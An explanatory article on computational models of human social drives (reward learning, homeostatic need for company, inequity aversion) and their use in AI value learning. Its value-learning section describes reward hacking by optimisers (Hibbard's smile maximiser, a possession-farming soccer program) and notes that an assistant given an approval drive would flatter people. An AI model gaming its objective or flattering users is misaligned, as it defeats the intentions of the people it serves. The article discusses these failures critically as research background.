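# Computational models of human social drives and their use in value learning

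## Reward, drives and the problem of learning human values

People look for company, care how others fare, want approval and resent unfair treatment. Computational models of human social drives express these motives as mathematical rules that assign numbers to situations, and as learning procedures that turn those numbers into behaviour. In this literature, a drive is an innate source of motivation. Hunger is the usual example, and some models treat the need for company the same way, as a quantity that the body keeps near a set level. Neuroscientists fit the models to choices and brain scans, economists use them to predict how people divide money, and machine learning researchers use them to build simulated agents. The models are also relevant to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because a system meant to serve human values needs some way to learn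 what they are.

### Learning from reward

Most of these models borrow their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, which the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes as learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Suppose a girl who has just moved to a new school chooses between two tables every lunchtime. The state is what she perceives when she enters the canteen, mainly who is sitting where. The action is her choice of table. The reward is 1 if the others welcome her and 0 if they ignore her, and the reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers. Her policy is how she chooses a table in each state. Her learned value for a table is her current estimate of the reward that joining it will lead to.

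When a woman is welcomed in a canteen, the reward is her brain's response to the welcome. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) stress in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that all of an animal's reward signals arise inside the animal, even when something outside triggers them.

The simplest learning rule, which Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, set out for social neuroscientists, corrects the estimate after every lunch:

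new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what she got and what she expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each error moves the estimate. If she rates a table at 0.5 and her α is 0.2, a welcome produces an error of 0.5 and raises the value to 0.6. If the same table ignores her the next day, the error is −0.6 and the value drops to 0.48. With an α of 0.9, those two lunches would have taken the value to 0.95 and then down to 0.095, because the estimate would depend almost entirely on the most recent lunch.

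Another formula, the softmax, turns values into choices. The probability that she picks table A over table B is 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B))), where β measures how reliably she chooses the option she values more. With values of 0.6 and 0.5 and a β of 5, she joins table A about 62% of the time. To fit the model to a real person, researchers search for the α and β that make that person's sequence of choices most probable.

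Rewards often come late. A table of reserved people may offer little for weeks before they become friends, so Sutton and Barto define the value of a state as the total reward an agent can expect from there onward. A common method, Q-learning, handles the delay by replacing the reward in the brackets with the reward plus γ times the value of the best action available next, where γ is a discount slightly below 1. Over repeated lunches, the value of the friendship spreads back to the awkward first weeks that lead to it.

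All of this is model-free learning, in which the girl links actions to outcomes without needing to know why a table is friendly. In model-based learning, she also represents how her surroundings work. If she knows that one classmate is the reason for the warm welcomes and sees that classmate move to the other table, she can follow at once. A model-free learner would need several unfriendly lunches at the old table to learn to switch. People seem to mix the two methods, in proportions that vary with who stands to gain or lose. In an experiment by Lockwood and Klein-Flügge, participants relied more on model-free learning when their choices spared someone else harm.

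### Fitness, reward, value and what people say they value

Four different things go by names like "what people want", and arguments about human values often slide from one to another.

- Evolutionary fitness is reproductive success, a score over a whole life.
- Primary reward is reward that innate machinery gives, without any learning.
- Learned value is an individual's acquired estimate of how much reward a situation or action will lead to.
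- Stated values are what a person says matters, if someone asks.

A father comforting a crying baby shows how fitness, primary reward, learned value and a person's values can differ. The example assumes that innate machinery makes the crying unpleasant to hear and the baby's warmth pleasant to feel. Comforting her probably helps her survive, so fitness and primary reward favor the same action. If she is adopted, comforting her does nothing for his own reproductive success, but the crying is just as unpleasant. An observer who mistook his primary reward for his values might give him earplugs, which would spare him the noise but leave her in distress. Rocking her has worked for months, so it has a high learned value, and he will keep doing it on a night when an ear infection makes movement painful for her, until a few prediction errors lower that value. When he holds her still for a vaccination,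 she screams and every immediate reward is against it, but he does it because he wants her to be healthy. He would also name her health if someone asked him what he values.

Singh and colleagues argue that we should expect the gap between fitness and primary reward. They consider an agent A with a fixed way of learning, a range of environments it may be born into, and a fitness function F that scores its whole life history. The optimal reward function, which need not resemble F, is the one that yields the highest expected F when A spends its life learning from it.

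In the main demonstration by Singh and colleagues, the best reward function penalised thirst, even though thirst has no direct bearing on fitness. An agent lives for 75,000 time steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. However, it cannot eat while thirsty, and after drinking it becomes thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, the best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty. It clearly outperformed the best reward function that tracked fitness alone. Fitness peaked when these two penalties differed by 0.04, and agents with a very strong reward for not being thirsty stayed by the water and ate too little.

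This result shows what is possible in a tiny world, where the experimenters could search the space of rewards exhaustively. Evidence from real animals is hard to get because nobody can watch a reward function evolve. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) cites this difficulty as its reason for simulating the process more faithfully. Its agents inherit a reward function from a parent, pass on a mutated copy and die of age or hunger, and no central procedure selects which agents reproduce.

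Another, simpler reason fitness could not serve as the reward is that an animal that learned only from death or failure to mate would learn too late. This point appears in an Asterisk essay on the ideas of Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, as grounds for inferring that evolution supplied many intermediate rewards for food and warmth, for play and exploration, and, in humans, for social bonding. On this view social motives are among the primary rewards, but the simulations do not test that, and researchers who directly study social reward disagree about it.

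### What counts as a social reward

Earlier reviewers defined social rewards very broadly, for instance as positive experiences that involve other people. *Defining Social Reward*, by Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues, examines what experimenters mean by the term. They collected every experiment they could find up to May 2022 that used it. Of these 384 studies, 276 were on humans and 108 on animals, mostly rodents. They found that experimenters used the term for two rather different subjects.

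| | Human studies | Animal studies |
|---|---|---|
| Most common rewards | feedback on performance (51%), faces (49%), smiles (39%) | social interaction (80%) |
| Another individual physically present | 15% | 95% |
| Two-way exchange | 17% | 82% |
| Median duration | about 2 seconds | 10 minutes |

In experiments, a human participant typically presses a button and sees a photograph of a smiling stranger, while a rat typically gets to spend time with another rat. Stijovic and colleagues attribute most of this difference to two dimensions, immediacy (how far the participant takes part in a live exchange) and intimacy (how rich the contact is to the senses). A finding about one end of either dimension may not hold at the other, and they cite evidence that the brain works differently during interaction than during observation alone.

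Definitions also differ on other points. Some researchers hold that a reward is social only if somebody directs it at the recipient, while others count a smiling face that isn't directed at anyone. Rodent researchers have counted access to a mate, while researchers studying humans usually treat sexual rewards separately. Researchers also dispute whether social reward is primary. Some point to newborns' early preference for faces and touch as a sign that these are rewarding from birth. Others argue that infants learn to value company because it brings food and shelter, which would mean that social reward is learned, but very early. The two accounts predict much the same behaviour in adults, so adult experiments, which make up much of the human literature, can hardly distinguish between them.

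Brain scans provide limited evidence about social rewards. Human studies commonly treat activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, as a sign that a stimulus is rewarding. Lockwood and Klein-Flügge point out that activity in the lower part of the striatum tracks prediction errors in both social and non-social tasks. In their reading, this fits a general learning signal better than a reward specific to helping someone. They also list other regions, such as the anterior cingulate gyrus, that may carry more specifically social signals.

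The review searched for a single phrase, so it leaves out work on "social reinforcement" or "social incentives", and it did not grade the quality of the studies. In 60% of the human studies, the participant receives something from another person, usually approval; in 3%, the reward comes from giving. Care for other people's welfare, the motive that matters most to many alignment researchers, rarely appears in the literature that uses this phrase. A definition that covers both receiving and giving would be a reward that depends on another individual's presence, behaviour or condition.

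### Value learning, and why not write the values down

Value learning means having an AI system learn what people value from evidence, instead of having programmers specify it by hand. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, gives the standard case for it, and one of its main examples is in effect a social reward function. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple recogniser of positive human emotion from faces, voices and posture, then building a machine that acts to produce as much of that emotion as possible. Soares objects that the highest score would go to a world full of tiny, easily made animatronic figures that imitate happiness. The goal counts happy-looking things without specifying their size or moral worth, so a powerful optimiser will push both to whatever extreme raises the count. Hibbard later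 accepted the criticism.

Soares argues that patching the goal does little good. If the designers require real humans, the machine may drug them, and if the designers then forbid drugs, it may stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly. After each patch, the machine maximises the count by the easiest method still allowed. Designers cannot list all these methods in advance. Soares cites a search algorithm that was set to evolve an oscillating circuit and instead turned tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up the signal from nearby machines.

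Milder versions of this failure are common. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) describes a soccer program that earned a fraction of a goal each time it took possession of the ball. It learned to vibrate its paddle against the ball, which counted as taking possession many times a second. Similarly, when the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths praised his young daughter for sweeping up crumbs, she dumped them back onto the floor so that she could sweep them up again.

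The examples show that short, simple goals go wrong, but not how close a long and careful description could get to human values. *But exactly how complex and fragile*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a hundred people writing for a hundred years might come fairly close, and that machine learning would do much better than a hand-written text, as it does with faces. Its author concedes that neither would capture human values exactly and is unsure how large the remaining gap would be. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a former defender of the strong claim now argues only that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts. Both pieces weaken the case for pessimism, but the comparison with faces supports learning values rather than writing them down.

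A machine that has learned what people want need not want it too. Soares notes that humans understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet use contraceptives anyway. It is also unclear where in a model of a person the values are. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* argues that training for predictive accuracy alone will not pick them out, because values exist at one level of description, above biology and below population statistics, and scoring a system on prediction gives it an incentive to model people at a lower level. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, observed that nobody had a simple rule that takes in observations of humans and returns their true values. *What is ambitious value learning?* considers such a rule worth seeking, even if nobody could run it, as a definition of the behaviour we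 want that would be correct given unlimited computing power.

### Two uses for a model of social drives

A model of human motives might help with the problem of learning human values in two separate ways. First, it can help researchers interpret behaviour. To infer a reward function from what someone does, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, they must assume something about the kinds of reward people respond to, and the model can supply that assumption. Second, engineers can build the model into an artificial agent as a reward function, so that the agent itself has something like the human motive.

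A man might praise his manager's plan in a meeting and complain about it afterwards. An AI assistant whose model of people leaves out the wish for approval may conclude that he likes the plan. An assistant that models this wish can discount the praise and give more weight to the complaint. But if engineers also build an accurate copy of the wish into the assistant itself, it will have its own motive to flatter the manager by praising the plan.

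An accurate model of people must include resentment and the pursuit of status, though few designers would want them in a machine. Conversely, a reward function might produce considerate agents even if it is quite false as an account of human psychology.

The two uses also differ in how much error they tolerate. For someone only observing people, smiles are a fair sign of happiness, since the two mostly go together in ordinary life. An agent that acts to produce smiles, as in Hibbard's proposal, will look for cases where people smile without being happy. The definition from Singh and colleagues also gives a reason to doubt that human rewards would transfer unchanged to a machine. Under that definition, the best reward function depends on how the agent learns and on the environments it meets, so rewards that work for a human child, with a child's brain and a family around it, may not work for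 a machine that has neither.

An agent that adopts the goals it infers from a person still has to convert them into goals on that person's behalf. Christian remarks that if a robot sees someone reach for a cup of coffee, it should want that person to have the coffee, not want the coffee for itself.

The two uses therefore need different evidence. A model used to interpret people should be judged by how well it accounts for human behaviour, including behaviour that wasn't used to fit it. A model used to design an AI's reward has to be tested on the agent, under conditions where the agent would benefit from exploiting the reward. The design also requires an AI system with a place for such a reward. The Asterisk essay, which is sympathetic to Byrnes, concedes that if large language models are enough for general intelligence, his account of the brain has little to offer AI safety. That concession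 applies mainly to design, because a model used to interpret people has to be true of people whatever kind of machine uses it.

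## The need for company as a regulated quantity

In the canteen example, a welcome was worth 1 however many welcomes the girl had already had that day. But a meal is worth more to someone who hasn't eaten since yesterday, and company may work the same way. An evening with a friend can be a relief after a week alone and a burden at the end of a long family visit. A reward function for a need of this kind has to depend on the person's state as well as the event.

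### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, supply a formula for such rewards. They wrote it for quantities like blood glucose, body temperature and water, so applying it to company is an extension of their theory. The state H is a list of regulated quantities h₁ to h_N. Each has a setpoint h*, the level that the organism acts to restore. In this model the drive is a number that measures how far the whole state is from its setpoints:

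D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m control how steeply the drive climbs as the deviations grow. An outcome that changes the state by K brings a reward equal to the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose company is the only regulated quantity, with a setpoint of 10 units, and n is 4 and m is 2. The drive is then the square of the deviation from the setpoint. If an evening with a friend supplies 3 units of company, its reward depends on the person's level beforehand.

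| Level before | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

Keramati and Gutkin show that when n > m > 1, the model reproduces several familiar features of appetite in an agent below its setpoint. Deprivation makes an outcome more rewarding, and larger outcomes are worth more, but with diminishing returns. At level 4, the first three units are worth 27 and the next three only 9, so the agent will prefer a certain three units to a coin toss between six and none, which is worth 18 on average. An unmet need also reduces the value of meeting another. If the person at level 4 is also six units short of food, the value of the evening drops from 27 to about 14.

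The agent must also discount future rewards. Without discounting, a person who goes from level 4 to level 10 collects a total reward of 36 by any route, even one that first sinks to level 1, because the later recovery offsets the earlier loss. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step and steps of three units, the direct route yields 35.1 and the detour only 23.9. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, in general, the behaviour that maximises reward for an agent that discounts also minimises deviations over time.

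Because the agent learns which actions lead to reward, it can act before a deficit appears, as people do when they make plans for a weekend they would otherwise spend alone. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which animals received ethanol after the same cue every day. Ethanol lowers body temperature, but over eight days the animals learned to raise their temperature in response to the cue, and the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal.

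The theory works well where researchers know the regulated quantity. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) applies it to rats short of salt, which drink sodium solutions eagerly and largely ignore potassium. The researchers tuned simulated rats to match this preference. The simulated rats then drank lithium as readily as sodium, as real rats do, because the two taste alike. The simulated rats' prediction errors also shrank as the shortage eased, in line with dopamine recordings from real rats.

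### Detector, control centre and effector

In 2019 Gillian Matthews and Kay Tye proposed that the brain regulates social contact in a similar way, and called this social homeostasis. *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis* (Cressy, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a review that Tye co-wrote, describes three components. A detector senses how much contact an individual is getting and how good it is. A control centre compares this with a setpoint. An effector then prompts the individual to approach others if there is a shortage, or to avoid them if there is a surplus. For a student who has just moved to a new city, the detector would register that her conversations are few and shallow, the control centre would compute a shortage, and the effector would push her to call a friend or join a club.

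Cressy and colleagues add two features that the formula from Keramati and Gutkin lacks. The first is a range around the setpoint within which contact can vary without triggering the effector, whereas in the formula any deviation produces some drive. The second is a setpoint that can shift. If the student's efforts keep failing, her setpoint may move toward the amount of contact she gets. The review also proposes that experience changes the width of the range, with brief, moderate stress widening it and severe stress narrowing it. These are hypotheses for future experiments. There is more direct evidence for the simpler claim that isolation creates a need and company satisfies it.

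### Evidence from isolated mice

The best of that evidence comes from mice, because experimenters can control exactly how long a mouse spends alone and switch its neurons on and off. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult sisters that had shared a cage, kept them alone for up to five days and then observed ten-minute reunions. In all six strains, mice interacted more after isolation than before it. This rebound grew with the length of isolation, but not beyond the fifth day. An hour together satisfied the need built up over five days alone. The isolated mice did not investigate objects more than usual and were no more anxious, so the effect seems specific to company.

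Liu and colleagues also found two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus, a region that helps control hunger and thirst. One group is active while a mouse is alone and goes quiet as soon as company arrives, and the other is active during the reunion. The more active the isolation neurons were, the stronger the rebound. Activating these neurons with light made mice that already had company seek more contact, and inhibiting them reduced the rebound. Mice also avoided a chamber in which the researchers activated the isolation neurons. These results fit the formula well, since an increase in drive should be unpleasant in itself and make company more rewarding. The groups were small, mostly between four and eleven mice, but results were similar in two strains.

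An earlier experiment found the same combination of effects in another part of the brain. In *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation*, Matthews, Nieh and colleagues (2016) kept mice alone for 24 hours. This strengthened the excitatory connections onto dopamine neurons in the dorsal raphe, a region in the brainstem. Moving a whole group to a new cage had no detectable effect on these connections. Activating the neurons made mice spend more time near a young mouse, but mice also avoided places where they received this stimulation. Inhibiting the neurons prevented the usual rebound in sociability after isolation but made no significant difference to mice living in groups.

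However, these dopamine neurons are unlikely to simply measure missing company. After isolation, their activity jumps when the mouse first meets another, which is when the isolation neurons in the hypothalamus stop firing. Matthews and colleagues also found that the effects of switching the dopamine neurons on or off depended on a mouse's rank in its group. A day alone may therefore create different needs in different animals, depending on the company they had before.

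### People alone for a few hours

Human experiments are shorter, and their results are less clear-cut. Livia Tomova's group scanned people's brains after isolation and after fasting. According to the review *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss*, the midbrain responded similarly in both cases, and the researchers likened the isolation response to craving. The two responses differed in the striatum, where social cues activated the caudate and food cues activated the nucleus accumbens.

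The shared midbrain response is limited evidence for homeostasis. Tomova, Tye and Saxe (2019), in *The neuroscience of unmet social needs*, point out that studies of addiction consistently find activity in the same reward circuit when people crave a drug. The response suggests that people wanted company after isolation, but it doesn't show whether a setpoint controls how much company they want.

People's own ratings support the analogy with hunger, though the social effect is smaller. *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* describes an experiment in which the same participants went without company in one condition and without food in another. Isolation raised their loneliness by 13 points and their desire for contact by 14. Going without food raised their hunger by 33 points and their desire for food by 35. Each kind of deprivation raised only the desire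 for what was missing, and the desire for contact grew with the number of hours alone.

Tomova, Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning*, did not find this growing desire in teenagers. They left each of 40 sociable people aged 16 to 19 alone in a room for three and a half to four hours, once with their phones and laptops and once without. Loneliness rose by about 1.0 standard deviations without devices and 0.6 with them. Craving for contact barely changed in either session, although they had predicted an increase. If loneliness is the signal that prompts people to seek company, craving should have risen with it.

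After total isolation, the teenagers decided faster whether to work for rewards, which Tomova and colleagues interpret as greater eagerness. Those who were much lonelier in isolation without their devices than with them sped up the most when the reward included pictures of people, but not when it included landscapes. There was some evidence that the teenagers learned faster from feedback, although their overall accuracy in the learning task did not improve. The session without isolation always came first, so practice could explain some of the differences between it and the later sessions. Practice is less likely to explain differences between the two kinds of isolation, because the researchers varied their order.

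In everyday life, loneliness does not reliably lead people to seek company. Reissmann, Stollberg and colleagues (2021), in *The role of state feelings of loneliness in the situational regulation*, asked 65 participants at a German university to report their loneliness and recent contact several times a day for two weeks. Loneliness predicted more contact later on some occasions and less on others, depending partly on how much contact the person had already had. The study does not refute homeostasis, because it was exploratory and students cannot always find company when they want it. But the occasions when loneliness predicted less contact are hard to reconcile with treating it as an appetite like hunger, which leads people to eat more.

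### What is the regulated quantity?

The comparison with hunger also has a deeper problem, which is that nobody can measure the need for company separately from the behavior and feelings it is meant to explain. Keramati and Gutkin motivate their theory by pointing out that the usual account of reward is circular, since it says that animals seek reward and that reward is whatever animals seek. Physiological stability avoids this circularity because researchers can measure it separately, for example by testing whether a rat's blood is short of sodium. If we infer a person's level of contact from how lonely she feels, and then explain her loneliness by her level of contact, our explanation is circular again.

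Hours spent with others are a poor candidate for the regulated quantity, though they would be easy to measure. People can feel lonely in a crowd, and Reissmann and colleagues cite a diary study in which lonely people did not necessarily have fewer contacts, but had less intimate ones with a wider variety of people. In mice, touch may be a large part of the regulated quantity. Liu and colleagues report that mice need touch both to detect that others are present and to satisfy their social need. The mice's isolation neurons may also provide the independent measure that the theory requires. In people, some of the need must respond to contact without touch, since the teenagers with phones were less lonely than those without.

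What people sense may also differ from what they need. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the immediate reward depends on an estimate of what an outcome will do for the body, and for food and drink this estimate comes from taste. They describe thirsty animals that learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount of water through a tube into the stomach, although both quenched thirst. Saccharin is the opposite case, since it tastes good but supplies no calories. A social counterpart of saccharin would feel like company at the time but leave the person just as lonely afterwards. Testing whether any particular kind of online contact does this is hard without knowing what the need for company consists of.

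Cressy and colleagues propose a single scale, social utility, defined as the quality of contact multiplied by its quantity. Ten hours of small talk at quality 1 then provide as much social utility as two hours with a close friend at quality 5. This is useful for modelling, but it implies that enough small talk could replace the friend entirely, which looks doubtful. Liu and colleagues found that even isolated mice were selective. They preferred a group to a single mouse and were less drawn than usual to new acquaintances, which suggests that they wanted their old companions back. An evening with friends may also bring approval, help or the chance of romance, each of which could meet a different need. Løseth, Eikemo and Leknes (2024), in *Opioid Regulation of Social Homeostasis*, note that meeting a potential sexual partner can create a social desire in someone who already had enough contact.

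One could represent these as separate quantities, each with its own setpoint, since the formula allows any number of quantities. The model would then fit more of the evidence, but it would also be harder to refute because it would have so many setpoints to adjust.

The rodent evidence also conflicts with the prediction that needs compete, which implies that a lonely animal should value food less and so eat less. Tomova, Tye and Saxe cite experiments in which isolated rodents ate more and took more alcohol and morphine. In one of these, an hour of daily contact with another rat eliminated the increase in morphine intake. *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* reports that mice also ate more during short isolation, and that those that ate the most were the most drawn to company afterwards. Isolation may increase the appetite for rewards in general,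 or food and drugs may partly make up for missing company, but a formula that treats the needs as separate distances can't represent either effect.

### Why lonely people may stop seeking company

Tomova, Tye and Saxe report that chronic loneliness usually goes with lower social motivation, whereas a hungry person keeps looking for food. In the comparison with fasting, chronically lonely people also had a weaker midbrain response to isolation and reported less craving. Animals show a similar change over time. The review *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* treats isolation as acute when it lasts under a week and chronic when it lasts over two weeks, because the harmful effects emerge at around two weeks and then worsen.

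A lower setpoint would explain the withdrawal. In the worked example, suppose that after a year alone the person's setpoint has fallen from 10 to 5. At level 4, an evening with a friend used to be worth 27. Now it takes her from one unit below the setpoint to two units above it, so its value is −3 and she stays at home. But on this account she should also have stopped feeling lonely, since her drive has dropped from 36 to 1. Chronically lonely people are distressed by their lack of connection, so a lower setpoint cannot fully explain their withdrawal. It might explain the behavior of people who have come to prefer solitude.

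Another explanation is that the need stays intact but the person's expectations change. Løseth and colleagues argue that people seek connection when the likely benefits seem to outweigh the risk of rejection, and avoid others when fear of rejection prevails. Suppose that a rejection lowers contact by three units. At level 4, with the original setpoint of 10, approaching someone is worthwhile if the chance of a welcome is above 62.5%, compared with 87.5% at level 8. Loneliness alone should therefore make people bolder, and they will withdraw only if their estimate of being welcome falls far enough to cancel this effect. There is some evidence that it does fall. Reissmann and colleagues cite research linking loneliness to negative social expectations, and an experiment in which hypnotically induced loneliness made people shyer and more afraid of negative evaluation.

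A woman who declines every invitation may have a low setpoint for company, or she may expect to be unwelcome. An observer who infers her needs from her behaviour, and assumes that people always seek what they lack, will in both cases conclude that she is content and leave her alone.

Drugs might also hide the need for company. Løseth and colleagues review a theory that opioids produced by the brain make social contact soothing, so that opioid drugs can stand in for it. After distressing isolation, these drugs typically reduce animals' efforts to get contact, and drugs that block opioid receptors increase them. In people, however, effects on social behaviour tend to be small and variable, and researchers have yet to test key parts of the theory. Finally, low motivation to seek company may sometimes lead to loneliness rather than result from it.

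### Could curiosity do the same work?

In the late 1990s the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal built a regulated need for company into Kismet, an expressive robot head at MIT. Kismet's social drive moved out of its preferred range when nobody interacted with the robot or when people overwhelmed it. The robot then behaved in ways that tended to attract people in the first case and put them off in the second. A separate drive made it seek stimulation from toys. A need like Kismet's gives a machine a reason to keep people nearby, but not to look after their well-being, unless its designers also make its internal state depend on those people's.

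An agent might not need a special social drive to seek out other people, because they are complicated and hard to predict, and curiosity alone might draw it to them. In the Google DeepMind paper *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) tested this idea in a very simple world where two agents move around a circle. Each agent receives the same signal when it crosses the other agent, a fixed object or a "shadow" that follows the other agent at a set distance. Only a crossing between the two agents gives both of them the signal. Human pairs who play this game with computer mice spend most of their time interacting with each other.

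To make the agents curious, the researchers gave each one a small neural network that predicts whether the next step will bring a crossing. If the network's confidence is p, the agent earns 1 − p when the prediction is right and pⁿ when it is wrong. The agent therefore earns the most when a confident prediction fails. Over five runs, curious agents showed no overall preference for each other, except briefly early in training. Fernando and colleagues explain that every predictor has limits, so an agent can keep finding surprises at those limits without a partner.

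The agents came to prefer each other when the researchers replaced curiosity with rewards for mutual responsiveness. One version rewarded an agent for copying a pattern it had just felt, or for producing a pattern that then came back to it. A looser version rewarded an increase in the mutual information between what an agent did and what it felt from its partner, which measures how much each reveals about the other. This rewarded both influencing the partner and being influenced by it. The preference persisted when a two-step delay forced the agents to anticipate each other instead of reacting. None of these rewards identified which signals came from the partner, but the agents still found each other because fixed objects cannot respond.

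Agents that earned rewards only for influencing their partner still spent as much time together. But the reward for being influenced mattered in another task, where one agent knew which half of the circle its partner should move to. Only the informed agent gained if the partner went there. It learned to guide its partner when the agents earned both rewards, but did much worse without the reward for being influenced. Openness to influence allows an agent to be taught, but it also allows others to steer the agent for their own benefit. Fernando and colleagues describe the guidance in this task as a form of manipulation.

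These simulations tested one definition of curiosity in a nearly empty world, where each agent learned to interact with a single partner. Curiosity might lead agents to seek company more readily in a world where people are by far the most interesting things. But it would still not easily explain the behavior of the isolated mice, which showed no extra interest in objects and less interest than usual in strangers. The rewards for mutual responsiveness do not explain the rebound either. They have no setpoint, so spending time alone does not make contact more valuable to these agents, and an hour together does not satisfy them.

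## Caring how outcomes are shared

None of the rewards described so far depends on how well anyone else is doing. In those models, a woman who has had enough company is equally content whether her companion is rich or destitute. But people often give up money to help others, or to stop others from getting more than them. Economists model these motives as social preferences, which are utility functions that depend on other people's outcomes as well as one's own. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the model assumes that people choose the outcome with the highest number. Economists infer these numbers from people's choices, so the numbers need not match any reward signal in the brain.

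### Disliking being behind and being ahead

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed a utility function for people who dislike inequality. For two people, it is:

U = own payoff − α × max(other's payoff − own payoff, 0) − β × max(own payoff − other's payoff, 0)

The parameter α measures how much someone dislikes having less than the other person, and β how much she dislikes having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, and that β lies between 0 and 1. If a person is ahead and her β is 0.5, she is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over, because giving it away costs her $1 and narrows the gap by $2. α has no upper limit. Someone who is behind and has an α of 4 would pay a dollar to make the other person lose just over $1.25. In larger groups, each person averages her gaps with all the others and ignores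 inequality among them.

The standard test is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder part of $10, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive offer. Suppose instead that her α is 1. An offer of $3 leaves her $4 behind the proposer, so it is worth 3 − 4 = −1 to her, and she refuses. An offer of $4 leaves her only $2 behind and is worth 4 − 2 = 2, so she accepts. A responder is indifferent when the offer is 10α / (1 + 2α) dollars, which is about $3.33 when α is 1. This threshold rises with α but never reaches $5.

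Real responders often refuse low offers. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt review, 60 to 80% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the money, and only 3% were below 20%. The pattern held in Indonesia with stakes worth three months' income. To match the refusals, Fehr and Schmidt assume a rough distribution of α. The last column of this table shows what a selfish proposer would earn on average by offering the least that each group would accept.

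| α | Share of responders | Lowest offer they accept | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | just above $0 | about $3.00 |
| 0.5 | 30% | $2.50 | $4.50 |
| 1 | 30% | $3.33 | $6.00 |
| 4 | 10% | $4.44 | $5.56 |

A proposer who cares only about money should therefore offer about a third of the total. Offers of exactly half are better evidence that proposers dislike being ahead, and Fehr and Schmidt estimate from the frequency of these offers that about 40% of people have a β above 0.5.

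The same people may behave differently under other rules. In one market game, nine proposers competed for a single responder, who could accept only the highest offer. In all four countries where researchers ran the game, the responder was getting everything within five or six rounds. The model predicts this for any α and β, because no proposer can prevent inequality by offering less, so each would rather outbid the others than lose to them.

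In experiments where people could contribute to a common fund that benefited everyone, 73% contributed nothing by the final round. When they could also pay to punish each other, about 80% contributed everything they had. In the model, a single person who hates earning less than others enough to punish free riders can make contributing worthwhile even for selfish people.

### A rival that weighs total welfare

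Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, object that games like these cannot isolate a dislike of inequality. When a responder refuses a low offer, she reduces inequality, but she also punishes someone who has treated her badly. Their own model has this form:

U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff

The weight w is ρ when the person is ahead and σ when she is behind. If the other person has misbehaved, w falls by θ. Fehr and Schmidt's two-person model is the special case where ρ = β, σ = −α and θ = 0. Charness and Rabin argue instead that σ is usually positive and ρ is larger than σ, which means that people want everyone to have more but care most about whoever has least.

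The two models make different predictions when a small sacrifice would help someone who will end up ahead. Suppose Ana can leave herself and a stranger with 4 dollars each, or give up 20 cents so that the stranger gets 7 dollars. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that she will refuse, whatever her α, because she would lose money and fall behind. If she follows Charness and Rabin's model with a σ of 0.1, she accepts, because the unequal outcome is worth 0.9 × 3.80 + 0.1 × 7 = 4.12, compared with 4 for the equal one.

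Charness and Rabin tested choices about how money is shared, using 29 games with 467 participants. About half the participants gave up a little money when this raised the total payoff, even though it increased inequality. Few would pay to reduce inequality by making someone else poorer, and only a minority reduced it this way when doing so was free.

However, someone with a positive σ would never refuse an ultimatum offer unless she also reacted to mistreatment. To refuse 3 dollars out of 10, her w must fall below −0.75, so with a σ of 0.1 she needs a θ above 0.85. Participants became more willing to reduce both payoffs after the other player had acted selfishly. These results suggest that refusals in the ultimatum game are at least partly retaliation. A high α estimated from these refusals may therefore be weak evidence of how someone feels about a richer neighbour who has done her no harm.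 Charness and Rabin don't claim to have refuted the earlier model, partly because it requires only that some people dislike inequality.

### Small gifts and avoided information

In the dictator game, one person divides the money and the other has no say. Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts that the person dividing it will give either nothing or half. Until the shares are equal, each dollar she gives costs her $1 and narrows the gap by $2, so it changes her utility by 2β − 1, where β is how much she dislikes each dollar of being ahead. This change is the same for every dollar up to half, so if giving the first dollar raises her utility, she does best by giving half. In experiments, people often give an amount in between. In one that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 20% of people gave nothing, 20% gave half and 60% gave something in between. In another, the figures were 40%, 40% and 20%.

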